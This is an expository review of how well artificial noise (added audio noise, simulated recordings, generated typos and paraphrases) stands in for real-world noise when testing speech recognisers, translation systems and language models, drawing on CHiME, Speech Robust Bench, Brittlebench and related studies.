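The Aurora tests of the early 2000s were an influential example of artificial noise. Aurora 2 digitally added noise at fixed strengths to recordings of people reading strings of digits. *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends* (Hirsch, 2001) describes a harder test that used newspaper sentences and a 5,000-word vocabulary. The Institute for Signal and Information Processing lists that test's noises as street traffic, train stations, cars, babble, restaurants and airports.

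The strength of the noise is given by the *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), which compares the energy of the speech with that of the noise in decibels (dB). At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the energy of the speech. To reach a chosen ratio, testers multiply the noise by a factor α and add it to the speech. *ASR Under Noise* (2025), which tests recognisers of Sundanese and Javanese, gives the usual formula:

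α = √(10^(−SNR/10) × E_speech / E_noise),

where E is the energy of each recording. If the speech has four times the energy of the noise and the tester wants 10 dB, α is √(0.1 × 4), or about 0.63.

The ratio works like a severity setting, but simply adding noise to speech leaves out much of what happens in real recordings. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2016), in *The third 'CHiME' speech separation and recognition challenge*, object that Aurora's mixtures don't reproduce the way sound varies on its path to a real microphone, and that its short noise samples lack the variety of everyday sound. People also talk differently in noisy places, where they may strain to be heard beside a road or almost whisper if strangers might overhear.

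Early evidence was still encouraging. Aurora 3 used recordings from real cars, and methods that did well on Aurora 2 tended to do well there too. But car noise is fairly steady, so it is one of the easier kinds to imitate.

### The same sentences in real and simulated noise

The first two challenges in CHiME, a series of public speech recognition competitions, used only simulated mixtures of speech and noise. The third, in 2015, added real recordings so that the two could be compared. Twelve Americans read newspaper sentences into a tablet with six microphones on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and beside busy streets. Four of them supplied the 1,320 real recordings for the final test.

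Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, explain how the organisers made a simulated version of each test recording. They took a recording of the same sentence made in a soundproof booth, delayed the sound to match the speaker's distance from each microphone, and added noise estimated from the real recording at the same SNR.

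The table gives the *word error rate* of the organisers' standard recogniser. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Place | Real recordings (%) | Simulated recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 51.8 | 20.6 |
| Café | 34.7 | 23.8 |
| Pedestrian area | 27.2 | 21.7 |
| Street | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| Average | 33.4 | 21.5 |

Simulated noise gave almost the same error rate as real noise for the street, but a very different one for the bus. Vincent and colleagues attribute most of the average gap to the speakers, who were less intelligible in noisy places than in the booth. The coverage assumption fails here because adding noise to a finished recording can't change how the person spoke. The size of the gap depends on who is speaking, though. For the four speakers whose recordings entrants used for tuning, the same recogniser's error rates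 were 16.1% on real noise and 14.3% on simulated noise.

Unclear speech may not be the whole explanation. It should also make the recordings harder for people, but *Deep Speech 2* (2015), which describes a speech recogniser for English and Mandarin, reports a larger relative gap between the recogniser and human listeners on CHiME's real noise than on its simulated noise.

The ranking of recognisers matters more than their error rates when choosing between them. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2017), in *The CHiME challenges*, report a strong correlation between real and simulated results across 26 systems, but with so many exceptions that they advise "extreme caution" about fully simulated competitions. The rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.66. One system came sixth on simulated noise, with an error rate of 6.9%, and 22nd on real noise, with 23.1%. The 15 systems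 with simulated error rates between 6% and 10% showed no significant correlation. The simulated test could therefore separate good systems from poor ones but was little help in choosing among the good ones. The entrants knew that the organisers would rank them on real recordings and probably tuned their systems accordingly, so the agreement might differ for systems tuned on simulated noise.

### One missing detail

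Many of the exceptions probably come from *beamforming*, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. Vincent and colleagues compare two versions. Delay-and-sum shifts the recordings so that the speech lines up, then adds them. MVDR cancels as much other sound as it can while preserving sound that comes straight from the speaker. The table gives error rates on the tuning recordings.

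| Method | Real recordings (%) | Simulated recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No beamforming | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| MVDR | 18.2 | 10.8 |

A developer with only the simulated recordings would have chosen MVDR, which hardly helps on real ones. In real recordings, some of the speech bounces off nearby surfaces and seems to come from another direction, so MVDR cancels part of the speech. The simulation included only the direct path from mouth to microphone. This is another failure of coverage, and a listener might never notice the missing reflections.

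Most other improvements on simulated recordings carried over to real ones. For instance, replacing a simple neural network with a more elaborate one reduced errors by 18% on real recordings and 21% on simulated ones. Vincent and colleagues conclude that for most methods, the relative gain on simulated noise predicts the gain on real noise.

Better simulation can also narrow the gap. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) measured how sound travelled from each speaking position in a real apartment and applied the measurements to studio recordings of the four speakers who were also recorded there. Error rates on the simulated recordings were within 1.0 to 2.5 points of those on the real ones. But the simulation required measurements taken in the apartment, and developers can't take them in a place they haven't foreseen.

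### Training on simulated sound

Simulated noise has been more reliable for training than for testing. When one CHiME team removed the real recordings from its training data and kept only the simulated ones, its error rate on real test recordings rose by 4% in relative terms.

*NOPE-HYPE* (2026) compares kinds of noise for training two speech models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, with 50 hours of English–Hindi data in each case. Simulated noise from everyday surroundings worked about as well as real noise from 12 environments. Gaussian noise worked much worse, especially for Whisper, so it doesn't cover the noise found in those environments.

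Training on simulated sound also makes a simulated test less informative. *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) describes a recogniser trained on artificial children's voices. Its error rate was 2.1% on new artificial voices and 16.4% on real children. The artificial voices were not real recordings with added noise, but the assumption that the test is new to the model fails here in the same way as when image augmentations resemble the test.

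### A broader speech benchmark

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach of ImageNet-C to speech. The benchmark has 114 distortions, including background noise, echo, changes of pitch and deliberate attacks. It also includes real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties. The last two columns of the table give the increase in word error rate over clean speech, divided by the estimated loss of sound quality.

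| Model | Error on clean speech (%) | Increase with added background noise | Increase at real gatherings, distant microphone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 3.1 | 40.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 45.7 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 48.3 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 13.1 | 69.5 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 77.3 |

Speech with added noise is much easier to recognize than speech recorded at a dinner party. The benchmark adds noise only at 10 to 40 dB, and people at a party also interrupt each other and sit far from the microphone. But the models' ranking under added noise still predicts their ranking under real noise well. Across the nine English models in the main results, the rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.95, compared with 0.43 between clean error and the last column. This supports the common-robustness assumption better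 than most of the image results do, though nine models from five families are a small sample.

Whisper large was the most robust on average, and Shah and colleagues suspect that its training data included film soundtracks, music and speech recorded in many kinds of room. If so, the assumption that the distortions were new to the model is false for some of them. These results are from 2024, and newer recognisers may do better.

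### Misspellings by machines and by people

In text, the artificial distortions are usually spelling errors. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested systems that translated French, German and Czech talks into English. They used four kinds of artificial error:

- swapping two neighbouring letters (noise → nosie)
- shuffling all letters except the first and last (noise → nisoe)
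- shuffling every letter (noise → iones)
- replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard (noise → noide).

The human errors were misspellings from Wikipedia's edit histories and language learners' essays, which were substituted for the correct spellings wherever those words occurred in the talks.

The table gives BLEU scores for one French system. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. "Scrambled" means every letter is shuffled.

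| Training text | Clean test | Scrambled | Keyboard typos | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Human errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of error almost eliminated the damage from that kind but did not help with the others, so the common-robustness assumption fails. The system trained on keyboard typos did slightly worse on human errors than the one trained on clean text. The score of 36.0 is inflated because the training and test errors came from the same lists. In the first row, human errors did less damage than typos, but they affected only 41% of the words, while the typos affected every word.

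The four artificial noise types also don't directly produce two common kinds of human error. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German human errors and found that 34% came from the sound of the word, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% were missing letters.

Testing on artificial errors could also lead to choosing the wrong system. In Czech, three systems scored 7.1, 2.9 and 1.4 with artificial keyboard typos, but 10.2, 11.4 and 11.9 with human errors, which reversed their order. In German, the order was the same on both tests.

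A later study had more success with training. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) trained models on a mixture of four kinds of artificial letter errors, which recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to human misspellings. On the hardest German test, the score rose from 12.5 to 23.3. But the same training had no significant effect on MTNT, a test made from Reddit comments, which contain slang and odd grammar as well as misspellings.

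### Large language models and generated errors

Recent tests of language models mostly use software-generated errors and rewordings. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered six sets of multiple-choice questions in four ways. The table gives each model's drop in accuracy under the most harmful version of each type of change, averaged over the six sets.

| Model | Typos and spacing (points) | Extra characters around the prompt (points) | Added context (points) | Paraphrases (points) |
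|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of the eight models in the study, GPT-5's performance dropped the least from extra characters and the most from paraphrases, so robustness to one change poorly predicted robustness to another. A single type of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. All these models are now at least a generation old.

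Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four wordings and another correctly in only two. The variance of its eight results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) is 0.1875. The average variance within a question is 0.125, so wording accounts for two thirds of the total. In their tests, wording accounted for up to half, although some of that may be random variation because each model answered each wording only once.

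The small effect of most paraphrases may be misleading, because GPT-4o wrote them. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise a question and so make it easier, in which case the paraphrases don't cover the wording of real users. Researchers use language models partly because there are too many questions to rewrite by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, paraphrases 53,966. *Say It Another Way* (2025) calls its method "user-grounded" but also has GPT-4o and DeepSeek write the variations under fixed rules.

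Few studies compare generated errors with those of real users on the same models. The closest is *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its program imitates typing by replacing letters with those on neighbouring keys, swapping letters typed by different hands and putting more errors in long words. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos looked natural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 for typos made without regard to the keyboard. The program's typos looked significantly more natural in 11 of 12 languages, all except Arabic.

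Models coped better with the realistic typos than with the crude ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models had been trained on similar human typos. If so, the realistic typos were not new to the models, and crude typos would be the better test of unfamiliar input, though they would overstate the errors caused by ordinary typing. Realistic typos in 10% of words still lowered the Qwen models' average score on a reading test from just over 50 to about 45.

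Showing that generated errors look natural is weaker evidence than showing that they match real mistakes. Researchers could compare the two directly by copying CHiME's design. They would collect misspelt questions from users, correct them by hand, add generated errors to the corrected versions and run the same models on the original, corrected and corrupted questions.

### Edits that change the answer

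Corrupting text can also change the correct answer, which is rarer with images. A truck in light fog is still a truck, but removing "not" from "Which of these is not a mammal?" reverses the question. The edited question is no longer a covariate shift, and a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. This problem must be ruled out before the three assumptions matter, because otherwise the score doesn't measure robustness.

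In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model graded students' answers that software had altered. Replacing words with synonyms reduced its reliability more than typos did. Some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so the grader may have been right to mark those answers wrong.

Other edits keep the facts but change the task. In *LANTERN* (2026), typos reduced accuracy moderately, while replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with "None of these" reduced it a lot. After that replacement, the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising a familiar answer, so accuracy may drop more partly because the question is harder.

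Checking for such changes takes human judgement. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to reword grading instructions and had people rate how far each pair of versions asked for the same task. The average rating was 76 out of 100, which the paper describes as high, but it leaves room for real differences in meaning. Romanou and colleagues required only that an edit preserve the correct answer and the information needed to find it. A language model checked samples of every type of edit, and three experts checked the riskiest types. They found that 99.8% of the cases kept all the crucial information.

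Zhao and colleagues avoid some of the problem by never putting typos in numbers, whether written as digits or words, though they accept that this makes the errors slightly less realistic. Real users mistype numbers and leave out "not", and a test that excludes such mistakes can't show whether a model would notice that something was wrong and ask.
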